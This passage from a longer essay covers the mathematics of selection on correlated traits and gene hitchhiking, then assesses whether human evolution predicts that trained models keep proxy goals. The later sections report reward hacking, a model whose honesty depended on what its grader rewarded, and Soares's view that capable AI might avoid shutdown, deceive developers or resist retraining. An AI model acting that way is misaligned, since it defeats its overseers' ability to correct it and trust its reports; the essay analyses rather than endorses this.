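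Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini are right that when two traits are correlated, their correlation with fitness doesn't show which one increases fitness. They are also right that selection can't change the frequency of one trait without the other if every organism has both or neither, which Sober concedes. Biologists learned that hearts are useful because they pump from physiology, not from the general theory of selection. But Sober is right that there is a causal difference between the traits even when nobody can observe it in the population. The difference starts to matter as soon as an organism has one trait without the other. For example, a mutant with a silent heart could live normally, but one whose heart thumped without pumping would die.

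### The mathematics of correlated traits

Most traits are only partly correlated, and biologists can calculate how far selection on one will move another. The standard method comes from Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, who separate selection from the evolutionary response to it. Selection changes a population within a generation, for example when small birds die in a storm. The response is the genetic change from one generation to the next, and it requires heritable variation. Lande had derived the equation for it a few years earlier:

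response = Gβ

Here β, the selection gradient, states how much fitness changes with each trait when the other traits stay constant. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. A trait's variance measures how much heritable variation it has. The covariance of two traits measures how far that variation goes together, so that parents who pass on more of one trait also tend to pass on more of the other. For two traits, LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, a textbook chapter, writes the equation out as

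response of trait 1 = V₁β₁ + Cβ₂

response of trait 2 = V₂β₂ + Cβ₁

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances and C is the covariance.

Suppose both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.8 and β = (0.5, 0), so that only trait 1 affects fitness. In each generation, trait 1 rises by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and trait 2 rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, even though trait 2 doesn't benefit the organisms that have it. Biologists call the change in trait 2 a correlated response. After 10 generations, trait 1 has risen by 5 and trait 2 by 4.

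If the covariance then drops to zero, trait 2's response becomes 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.5 = 0, so the trait stays at +4. It falls only if there is selection against it. With β₂ = −0.1, it loses 0.1 per generation and takes 40 generations to return to where it started, four times as long as it took to rise.

If the same selection against trait 2 had applied from the beginning, it would have slowed the trait's rise without stopping it. With the covariance back at 0.8 and β = (0.5, −0.1), trait 2 still rises by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 per generation. The selection against trait 2 also slows the useful trait, which rises by 0.42 instead of 0.5. Selection against trait 2 would have to reach 0.4 to stop its rise.

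The covariance has a similar effect during the decline. Suppose trait 1 no longer affects fitness but the traits are still correlated, so that β = (0, −0.1). Trait 2 then falls by 0.1 per generation, and the covariance lowers trait 1 by 0.08. The covariance also slows the response when selection favours raising one trait and lowering the other. If β = (0.5, −0.5), each trait changes by only 0.1 per generation, compared with 0.9 when selection favours an increase in both.

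A gradient of −0.1 is realistic. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) cites an analysis of published measurements in which the average gradient was 0.16, meaning that relative fitness changes by 16% per standard deviation of the trait. A later estimate that allowed for sampling error put the average as low as 0.05. At 0.05, the decline in the example would take 80 generations. The example also assumes that G stays constant, which is less likely to hold over more generations.

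### Correlated responses in flies, finches and snakes

The clearest demonstrations come from experiments that select for only one trait. The biologist Gerald Wilkinson bred stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks. In each generation, he measured 50 males per line, then bred from the 10 with the longest stalks relative to their bodies in some lines and the 10 with the shortest in others. He picked the females at random. After 10 generations, the ratio of eye-stalk length to body length averaged 1.29 in males from the long-stalked lines and 1.14 in those from the short-stalked lines. The females had diverged too, to 0.90 and 0.82, a difference about half as large as that between the males.

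A trait can increase even while selection acts against it. LibreTexts describes a population of Darwin's finches in which 15% of 634 birds survived from 1976 to 1977. Survival favoured heavier birds and deeper bills, with selection gradients of 0.477 and 0.528. The gradient for bill length was −0.144, so among birds of the same weight and bill depth, a longer bill was, if anything, a slight disadvantage. Yet average bill length rose from 10.63 to 10.95 millimetres in the next generation. Bill length had genetic correlations of 0.95 with weight and 0.90 with bill depth, so selection on those two traits increased it too.

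Selection for a trait can also be hidden when survivors are simply compared with the dead. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) reproduces an analysis of 94 bugs that Arnold collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive. The survivors' thoraxes were 0.06 standard deviations smaller than average, but the selection gradient for thorax size was strongly positive at 0.58. Bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have long wings, which were strongly selected against. Multiplying the correlation between the two traits (0.71) by the wing gradient (−0.74) gives −0.53, which nearly cancels the advantage of a large thorax. Two other correlated measurements account for the rest of the difference between the gradient and the observed change.

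That calculation describes survival within one generation, so it uses the correlation between the bugs' measurements, whatever its source. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2021) emphasize that the next generation inherits only the genetic part of such a correlation. If some plants are both tall and leafy only because they grow in better soil, choosing the tall ones gives a leafier set of parents but doesn't make their offspring leafier.

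Arnold also used the equation in reverse to estimate how much past selection would explain a difference between populations. Garter snakes in inland California have about 16 more body vertebrae and 10 more tail vertebrae than snakes near the coast. Given the genetic covariance between the two counts, direct selection accounts for 91% of the difference in the body but 51% of the difference in the tail, with the other 49% resulting from selection on the body. Holsinger warns that this estimate assumes a constant G and attributes the whole difference to selection, although isolated populations also drift apart by chance.

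All these gradients, except in the fly experiment, come from observing natural variation, so a trait that merely correlates with fitness can appear to cause it. If well-fed birds grow longer tails and also attract more mates, a regression will show an advantage for long tails even if females ignore them. Svensson describes how Malte Andersson ruled this out in the long-tailed widowbird by cutting and gluing males' tails to change their length. Longer tails did increase mating success. Without such experiments, the estimates depend on which traits researchers chose to measure. Morrissey, Parker and colleagues (2012) point out that the equation gives valid predictions only if researchers have measured every factor that causes the link between traits and fitness, which they rarely if ever do.

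### Hitchhiking and recombination

Genetic covariance between two traits has several sources, and they differ in how easily the association breaks. In pleiotropy, one gene affects both traits. Shuffling genes between parents can't separate the effects of a single gene, so the association lasts until other genetic changes alter one effect without the other.

Separate genes can also be inherited together because they are close to each other on a chromosome. If a useful mutation arises next to a useless gene variant, the variant spreads with the mutation, which is called genetic hitchhiking. Even a harmful variant can spread this way. If the mutation raises fitness by 5% and the variant lowers it by 1%, a chromosome with both still has an advantage of about 4%, so both become more common.

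Recombination breaks up these pairs. When an organism makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange sections, so a variant can end up without its old neighbour. Biologists measure the association between variants A and B as

D = (share of chromosomes with both) − (share with A) × (share with B)

which is zero when having one variant says nothing about having the other. If recombination separates the two positions with probability r per generation, then with random mating and no selection

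D in the next generation = (1 − r) × D

For genes on different chromosomes, or far apart on the same one, r is 0.5, so the association between them halves every generation. After 10 generations, less than 0.1% of it is left. At r = 0.01 the association takes 69 generations to halve, and at r = 0.0001 it takes about 6,900.

How far a hitchhiker gets depends on whether recombination separates it from the useful mutation before the mutation has finished spreading. Take a mutation with a 5% advantage that starts on 1 chromosome in 10,000, and a neutral variant that is present only on that chromosome. A standard calculation gives the share of the population that ends up with the neutral variant:

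| Chance of separation per generation | Final share with the neutral variant |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 2 (unlinked) | about 0.01% |

After recombination breaks the association between a neutral variant and the useful mutation, a variant that has reached 83% stays near 83%, apart from random drift. This matches the result of setting the covariance to zero in the two-trait example. If the variant reaches 100%, selection has no alternative to favour, so its variance and response in the equation are both zero. Even a harmful variant then stays until a mutation or an immigrant brings the alternative back.

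Mating patterns can keep rebuilding an association between genes that recombination breaks down. LibreTexts gives the example of long tails in males and a preference for long tails in females. Females with the preference tend to mate with long-tailed males, so their offspring inherit both sets of genes. The preference can then spread through selection on tails, even if it doesn't itself improve survival. If females began to mate at random, the association would decay, halving each generation for unlinked genes.

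### How long traits last once they stop helping

Biologists call selection "relaxed" when whatever made a trait useful weakens or disappears, for example when a predator dies out. In the two-trait example, a trait that doesn't reduce fitness then lasts forever, because the equation leaves out mutation and chance. In a real population, mutations gradually damage the genes behind the trait, because selection no longer removes those mutations.

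This decay can be far slower than loss through selection against the trait. If mutation disables one in a million copies of a gene per generation, half the copies still work after about 690,000 generations. But if the trait lowers fitness by 1% and one organism in a thousand already lacks it, organisms without it make up half the population after about 690 generations.

Richard Lenski's team has grown 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* on glucose since 1988, so the bacteria have had no use for their ability to live on other sugars. *Mechanisms Causing Rapid and Parallel Losses of Ribose Catabolism in Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli B* (Cooper, Schneider and colleagues, 2001) found that all 12 had lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. Mutants without this ability were 1 to 2% fitter on glucose than their ancestor. When the researchers restored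 the deleted genes in two of the mutants, the advantage disappeared.

Mutations also removed the genes for using ribose unusually often, in about 5 of every 100,000 cells per generation. But mutation alone would have left about 90% of cells able to use ribose after 2,000 generations. If the mutants had a 1.5% advantage and there were no other genetic differences, half the cells would have lost the ability after about 380 generations. The mutants' advantage therefore explains why the loss was so fast and happened in every population.

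The same populations kept many other abilities for far longer. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution of Substrate Specificity in Escherichia coli* (Leiby and Marx, 2014) reports tests of these populations after 50,000 generations on glucose. Declines in growth on other foods were much less widespread than earlier tests had suggested, and growth on several had improved. Populations with high mutation rates had lost more, as one would expect if most of these abilities did little to slow growth on glucose and decayed mainly through random mutations.

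Drug resistance provides two cases from outside the laboratory. Malawi stopped using chloroquine against malaria in 1993, when most of the country's parasites were resistant. *Reemergence of Chloroquine-Sensitive Plasmodium falciparum Malaria after Cessation of Chloroquine Use in Malawi* (Kublin, Cortese and colleagues, 2003) reports that the share of infections with the genetic marker of resistance fell from 85% in 1992 to 13% in 2000. Such a rapid fall suggests that resistance put the parasites at a disadvantage once the drug was gone. Later genetic work by Laufer and colleagues indicated that sensitive strains that had survived the years of drug use multiplied again, rather than resistant parasites mutating back. If resistance had reached 100%, it could have declined only after new mutations arose or sensitive parasites arrived from elsewhere.

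British doctors cut sulphonamide prescriptions from about 320,000 in 1991 to 7,000 in 1999, but resistance to these antibiotics did not decline. Enne, Livermore and colleagues (2001), in *Persistence of Sulphonamide Resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK despite National Prescribing Restriction*, found resistance in 39.7% of hospital E. coli samples in 1991 and 46.0% in 1999. The resistance genes often shared a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on as a unit, with genes for resistance to other antibiotics. Doctors still prescribed those other drugs, so selection for the neighbouring genes could have kept sulphonamide resistance common. In such a case, a trait continues to be selected after its original benefit is removed.

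Something similar may explain how long animals keep fearing predators they no longer meet. Tammar wallabies on Australia's Kangaroo Island have lived apart from most of their mammalian predators for about 9,500 years. In *Insular Tammar Wallabies Respond to Visual but Not Acoustic Cues from Predators*, Blumstein, Daniel and colleagues (2000) found that they still reacted to the sight of such predators, but not to their sounds. In *A Test of the Multi-Predator Hypothesis*, Blumstein, Daniel and Springett (2004) reported that wallabies on a New Zealand island without any predators had lost defensive behaviour after only about 130 years. The hypothesis is that defences against different predators evolve together, so one remaining predator, such as the eagles on Kangaroo Island, can maintain them all. A comparison of two islands can't establish this, and the wallabies' own experience may explain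 part of the difference.

An animal can also lose a structure because one genetic switch is off, while the genes that would build it remain intact. Marshall, Raff and Raff (1994), in *Dollo's Law and the Death and Resurrection of Genes*, estimated that such silent genes have a reasonable chance of being reactivated after 0.5 to 6 million years. They also estimated that after more than 10 million years, mutations will have destroyed the genes unless selection maintains them for another function.

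## Whether the comparison with evolution holds for trained models

Writers on AI risk often cite human evolution as evidence that proxies persist. Natural selection gave humans desires that helped their ancestors reproduce, and people still have those desires even though the link to reproduction has weakened. Whether we should expect the same of trained models depends on how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection.

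### The argument from human evolution

A widely debated version comes from Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. His argument uses the idea of inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an organism passes on its genes, both through its own offspring and through the relatives it helps. It has five steps:

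1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised genetic fitness.
2. Our ancestors could not reason about fitness. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their surroundings these wants led to surviving offspring.
3. Humans later became clever enough to understand fitness and to change their surroundings. They invented contraception, so sex no longer had to lead to children.
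4. The wants stayed. People who understand fitness still eat for pleasure, and they would resist anyone who told them to calculate the genetic value of each meal instead.
5. A model trained for some objective may therefore come to want things that merely accompanied that objective, and may go on wanting them when it is capable enough to get them in other ways.

Soares adds the example of ice cream in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Humans evolved a complicated set of tastes, in which ice cream is good frozen but not melted, rather than a preference for whatever food would help their genes most. He expects AI systems to care about "a bunch of correlates of the training signal" in equally odd and specific ways.

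The biology in the first two steps is fairly standard. An earlier essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, describes how our taste buds, adapted to near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, now operate in a world of cheap chocolate. Soares defends the claim about humans at more length in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He imagines an offer to replace someone's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that is better at the same job, such as finding safe places with plenty of food. An organism that cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse. He also doubts that parents would stop loving their children if the children gave up their genomes and moved to silicon.

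He makes a separate claim, which he considers more controversial, that an AI would create little of value if it cared about human good only as much as we care about fitness. He argues that small mismatches between two goals grow when a system pursues one of them to an extreme. One commenter replies that humans might yet do very well by evolution's standard, because settling the galaxy would raise their genetic fitness far more than any other animal has raised its own.

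Soares also concludes that an AI system's abilities will at some point extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. He calls this a "sharp left turn". Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so he expects training to give different systems similar abilities, but he sees nothing that pushes their goals towards ours as strongly. For the same reason, he gives little weight to a model's good answers to moral questions. Chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he doesn't think a cleverer chimp would therefore be more likely than a cleverer squirrel to give up its hunger once it understood genetic fitness.

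Selection has had very little time to act on the new situation. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, fewer than three human generations ago. In the earlier example of a trait that lowers fitness by 1%, half the population still had it after about 690 generations, or about 17,000 years for humans. If the trait lowered fitness by 10%, the same decline would still take about 1,700 years. Genetically, then, the human case is close to testing a model after its weights have been frozen, so the fact that people still have these wants is weak evidence about what continued selection would do to them.

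### Fitness as a measure of selection

Kaj Sotala objects in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that evolution never optimized humans for fitness the way a developer optimizes a model to classify pictures. He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. She has 100 moths, each with two copies of a colour gene. 36 moths have two pale copies, 16 have two dark copies, and 48 have one of each. She breeds all the moths with two pale copies, three quarters of the mixed ones and half of those with two dark copies.

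If each parent contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, the 120 pale copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark ones become 2,600. The pale variant therefore has a fitness of 5,400/120 = 45, and the dark variant 2,600/80 = 32.5. These figures measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths. It would be odd to say she is breeding for fitness, because any colour she preferred would have the higher figure. Sotala points out that the arithmetic is the same when birds do the selecting.

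In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark moths did better in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones did better again when the air cleared. In some bacteria, the favoured trait changes in a cycle. A strain that makes a toxin and its antidote kills its rivals, but once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy and the bacteria lose it. They then lose the antidote too, which makes the toxin useful again. A developer who trains an image classifier rewards the same thing throughout, so Sotala expects a model to pursue what training selected for more reliably than an animal pursues what evolution selected for.

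Sotala also denies that contraception broke a previously reliable link between sex and surviving offspring. Sex alone was never enough, because a baby dies without years of care. Foragers have long limited family size by infanticide or neglect. In one field study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Humans evolved to want sex, to want children and to look after children, and most people still want all three. He cites a 2022 study in which 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children. He concludes that the human case is, if anything, weak evidence that good behaviour survives an increase in ability.

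A commenter on the post accepts that humans have kept the drives they evolved with, and replies that this is all the argument needs, because the same drives lead to fewer children in modern surroundings. The commenter also thinks it reasonable to call survival and reproduction the target in the wild. A breeder who prefers pale moths arranges matters so that pale moths do best, whereas in nature the surroundings determine which colour does best. The commenter doesn't see the changing targets as a problem either, since a tactic also stops working for an AI that learns Go by playing against other AIs once its opponents learn to defend against it. Sotala answers that such a program is always rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria face selection for opposite traits at different times.

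The exchange led Sotala to separate two versions of the argument. He accepts the weak version, that a drive keeps working the same way when the surroundings change, whatever its original purpose, so we have no particular reason to expect a trained model to keep doing what its developers intended. He rejects the strong version, that we have good reason to expect the model's behaviour to become unrecognisable. The commenter thinks the weak version is enough to cause concern.

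So both sides agree that the drives persisted, but they disagree about how much behaviour can change while a drive stays the same. That depends on the drive. Blinking hardly changes with the surroundings. But people hated disease for thousands of years before they could act on that hatred by eradicating smallpox, which required actions unlike any their ancestors took. A model with a broad goal could similarly behave in new ways without any change in the goal.

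Sotala's way of describing selection is less reassuring when applied to trained agents. Training rewarded the coin agent while it ran to the right, and it kept running to the right. That was consistent with what training reinforced, but the developers wanted it to get the coin. On Sober's account too, there was selection for a taste for sweetness, because that taste helped our ancestors survive. In this respect, the taste is more like the kitchen robot's habit of lifting dishes, which is an earlier cause of reward, than its habit of going to the window.

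### Two levels of learning

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that the argument compares the wrong processes. Genes build a brain with a way of learning and built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness, and the brain acquires its particular wants during its lifetime. If a brain updates twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each generation of natural selection. When a person dies, everything their brain has learned is lost, except what culture passes on.

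Pope uses these figures mainly to explain humanity's sudden rise. Even if culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, he estimates that it advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model, so he sees no similar reserve for an AI to release. To repeat evolution's failure, he says, they would have to do three things:

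- build a learner whose own reward makes no mention of human values
- give it billions of times more optimization than the process that built it
- let it run without supervision

He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers learn nothing about their own cars from those explosions.

Distinguishing the two levels also changes what ice cream is evidence for. When a child eats ice cream, the reward circuits in her brain respond, and she wants more. Her taste for it is still rewarded each time she eats it, so it doesn't show that a taste can persist after its reward stops. Each person also starts learning afresh, so comparing our ancestors with ourselves is more like comparing two training runs that share a reward function but take place in different environments than like testing one model in a new environment with its weights frozen.

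Some defenders of the analogy instead compare evolution to the whole training run, and a human lifetime to what a language model learns within one conversation, while its weights stay fixed. This makes the human case more like testing a model after training has stopped. But a person's brain keeps receiving rewards and changing in response, whereas a model in a conversation usually gets no reward.

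A better reply to Pope's objection is that the failure doesn't require two levels of learning. Gradient descent set the coin agent's weights directly, with no separate learner inside, and the agent still ran past the coin. The objection weakens evolution as evidence about trained models, but it doesn't refute the conclusion that proxies can persist in them.

Another difference is that evolution could not aim at fitness directly. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope's reply to another researcher at Soares's institute, attributes the human outcome to our ancestors having no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for pursuing it. Human values, by contrast, appear throughout the training data of current AI systems. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that models have to learn early what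 people mean by helpfulness and honesty, which he thinks makes such concepts more likely to shape their motivations. He grants that a model could understand honesty without caring about it.

Training can build on concepts a model already has, which is a real advantage over natural selection, but some of those concepts are unwanted. A model that has learned what honesty is has probably also learned what a grader is. In the o3 run, the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what the model believed the grader rewarded. Even when a model has the right concept, training may not build on it.

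### The argument from lifetime learning

Another reply to Pope keeps Soares's conclusion but drops the comparison with evolution. In this thought experiment, an engineer who wants people to have many descendants designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. She gives it a learning algorithm and some sensible rewards, so that injuries hurt, sweet food tastes good to a hungry person, and exploring is fun. She tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts the settings until they do well there, and then leaves them alone.

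If the engineer came back today, she would find people who avoid walking under ladders, cover themselves in tattoos and explore imaginary landscapes from their sofas. Some take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them. She would have struggled to predict any of this, even though she knew the learning algorithm and every built-in reward. In the analogy, the engineer stands for AI developers, a human lifetime for a training run, and adults for trained models that go on to invent technology of their own.

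This version answers much of Pope's objection, because it compares training with learning in a brain and has an engineer design the rewards. But the engineer doesn't intervene for 100,000 years, which keeps one of the conditions Pope listed. AI developers can monitor and retrain their models, at least while they control them. The argument therefore applies best to systems that act for a long time without supervision.

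The ice cream example is also better evidence that a reward can have surprising results than that a want persists after its reward is removed, because sweet food still sets off the detectors that the engineer installed on the tongue. To test persistence, she would have to disconnect those detectors in adults who already loved ice cream and see how long they kept buying it. People on Ozempic show that a built-in want can lose its influence when it conflicts with other wants. But they don't take the drug for the sake of their genes, which fits Soares's claim that even people who understand fitness don't want to replace their tastes with it.

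### How genes and weights change

A gene that does nothing can become common by hitchhiking, which means being inherited along with a useful gene near it. This doesn't happen to weights under gradient descent, because a weight with no effect on the loss has a gradient of zero. It stays the same however much the neighbouring weights change, unless weight decay shrinks it.

Weights could hitchhike under a different training method. Suppose an engineer makes ten copies of a network, adds random noise to all the weights, and keeps the copy that performs best. The useless weights in that copy also keep their noise, so they have changed only because they were in the same copy as useful ones. Over many rounds these changes average out to zero, but a particular weight can still drift far from where it started.

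Reinforcement learning partly resembles evolution because it scores whole attempts. The kitchen robot's tapping didn't increase its reward on average, but it could still become more common if it happened to occur in high-scoring attempts in a few batches.

A proxy feature that affects the output is more like a correlated trait. Take a core feature and a proxy of equal size, each either +1 or −1, that agree 90% of the time. Their covariance is then 0.8. If the label equals the core feature and the loss is half the squared error, gradient flow changes the core weight a and the proxy weight b at the rates

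da/dt = 1 × (1 − a) + 0.8 × (0 − b)

db/dt = 1 × (0 − b) + 0.8 × (1 − a)

These equations have the same form as the one for two correlated traits. The covariance of the features replaces the genetic covariance, and each weight's distance from its best value (1 for the core feature, 0 for the proxy) replaces the selection gradient. If both weights start at zero, the core weight at first rises at a rate of 1 and the proxy weight at 0.8, the same ratio as in the earlier example of two traits with a genetic covariance of 0.8.

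The resemblance doesn't last. The solution for the proxy weight is

b = ½(exp(−0.2t) − exp(−1.8t))

The proxy's influence peaks at 0.34 at about t = 1.4 and falls to 0.07 by t = 10, although the correlation between the features is as strong as before. A useless trait that does an organism no harm doesn't decline like this. But a model that relies on an imperfect proxy makes an error whenever the proxy is wrong, so the proxy can start to lose influence during the original training. This happens far more slowly with logistic loss, and it doesn't happen at all with a perfect proxy.

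After a correlation ends, a trait that doesn't lower fitness or reward can persist in both evolution and training, as the neutral gene variant and the response to the absent proxy did in the earlier examples. Mutations eventually disable an unused gene. Networks don't mutate, but weight decay or training on other tasks may gradually change an unused pathway.

When a leftover does reduce growth or reward, ordinary policy gradients can remove it much more slowly than natural selection does. Suppose a gene variant lowers its carriers' growth rate by 0.1 per generation, and a habit in the one-logit model lowers reward by 0.1.

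| Starting frequency | Generations until a gene variant falls to 50% | Updates until a habit falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 46 | about 1,080 |
| 99.9% | about 69 | about 10,000 |

Generations and training updates are different units, so the figures are best compared within each column. When the alternative starts out ten times rarer, natural selection takes 1.5 times as long and the policy gradient takes about nine times as long. Organisms without the harmful variant multiply at the same relative rate however rare they are, whereas an ordinary policy gradient slows down when the model rarely tries the alternative. Natural policy gradients avoid this slowdown and match the evolutionary figures. With an ordinary policy gradient, though, a firmly established habit could be harder to remove than the comparison with evolution suggests.

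Developers can deliberately add training examples that separate the proxy from the goal, whereas in nature such cases arise only by accident. Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin in a few of the training levels. Soares himself grants that designers who foresee a problem and adjust their training have better chances than natural selection did.

Animal breeding is closer to training than evolution is, in that a breeder chooses which traits to favour. If careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness over many generations, we would expect friendly humans, at least in situations like those the breeders observed. But breeders also get traits they didn't choose, such as the breathing problems of pugs and bulldogs, which were bred for their looks.

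Selection can also fail to act on a trait if nothing in the environment responds to it. A tiger's coat looks orange to us, but its prey distinguish orange from green so poorly that the colour doesn't give it away. A developer's examples can have the same weakness. The maze agents that detected a yellow line through the green channel would learn nothing from a red decoy they could not detect. No example can separate the proxy from reward when the proxy is the grader's verdict.

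### What the surviving steps predict

Human evolution shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce minds that want other things. Sotala accepts the weak form of this claim, and the coin agent is more direct evidence that the same can happen in neural networks. This is a reason to expect some trained models to fail a frozen test, but we can't tell from it how many will fail or which proxies they will rely on.

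Networks with equal training results can behave differently on new data, so *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls for a theory of how structure in the data leads to structure in the model. The comparison with evolution doesn't supply that theory. Research on simplicity bias is incomplete, but it helps more than the history of human taste in predicting whether a network will use the sink or the window.

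The persistence of human wants is weak evidence that a model's wants will persist if developers keep training it. Human genes have had fewer than three generations to change since the pill was introduced, and the brain has never stopped rewarding sweetness. Neither case resembles fixing a model's reward and then continuing to update the same weights. When Beigi and colleagues did that, their model soon almost stopped reward hacking, but it quickly resumed when the flawed tests returned. Human evolution would not have helped predict the speed of either change.

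Soares remarks that people would fight to keep their enjoyment of food. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to avoid shutdown and deceive its developers if that serves its goals, and such a system might also interfere with training that would change those goals. Continued training can remove a misleading proxy only while the model keeps trying alternatives and the developers control the updates. The retraining experiments don't test for such interference, because the image classifiers and game-playing agents had no means of taking that control away. The human example is somewhat more informative here because people can understand the process that shaped them. They can learn why evolution made sex pleasurable, for example, and still use contraception.
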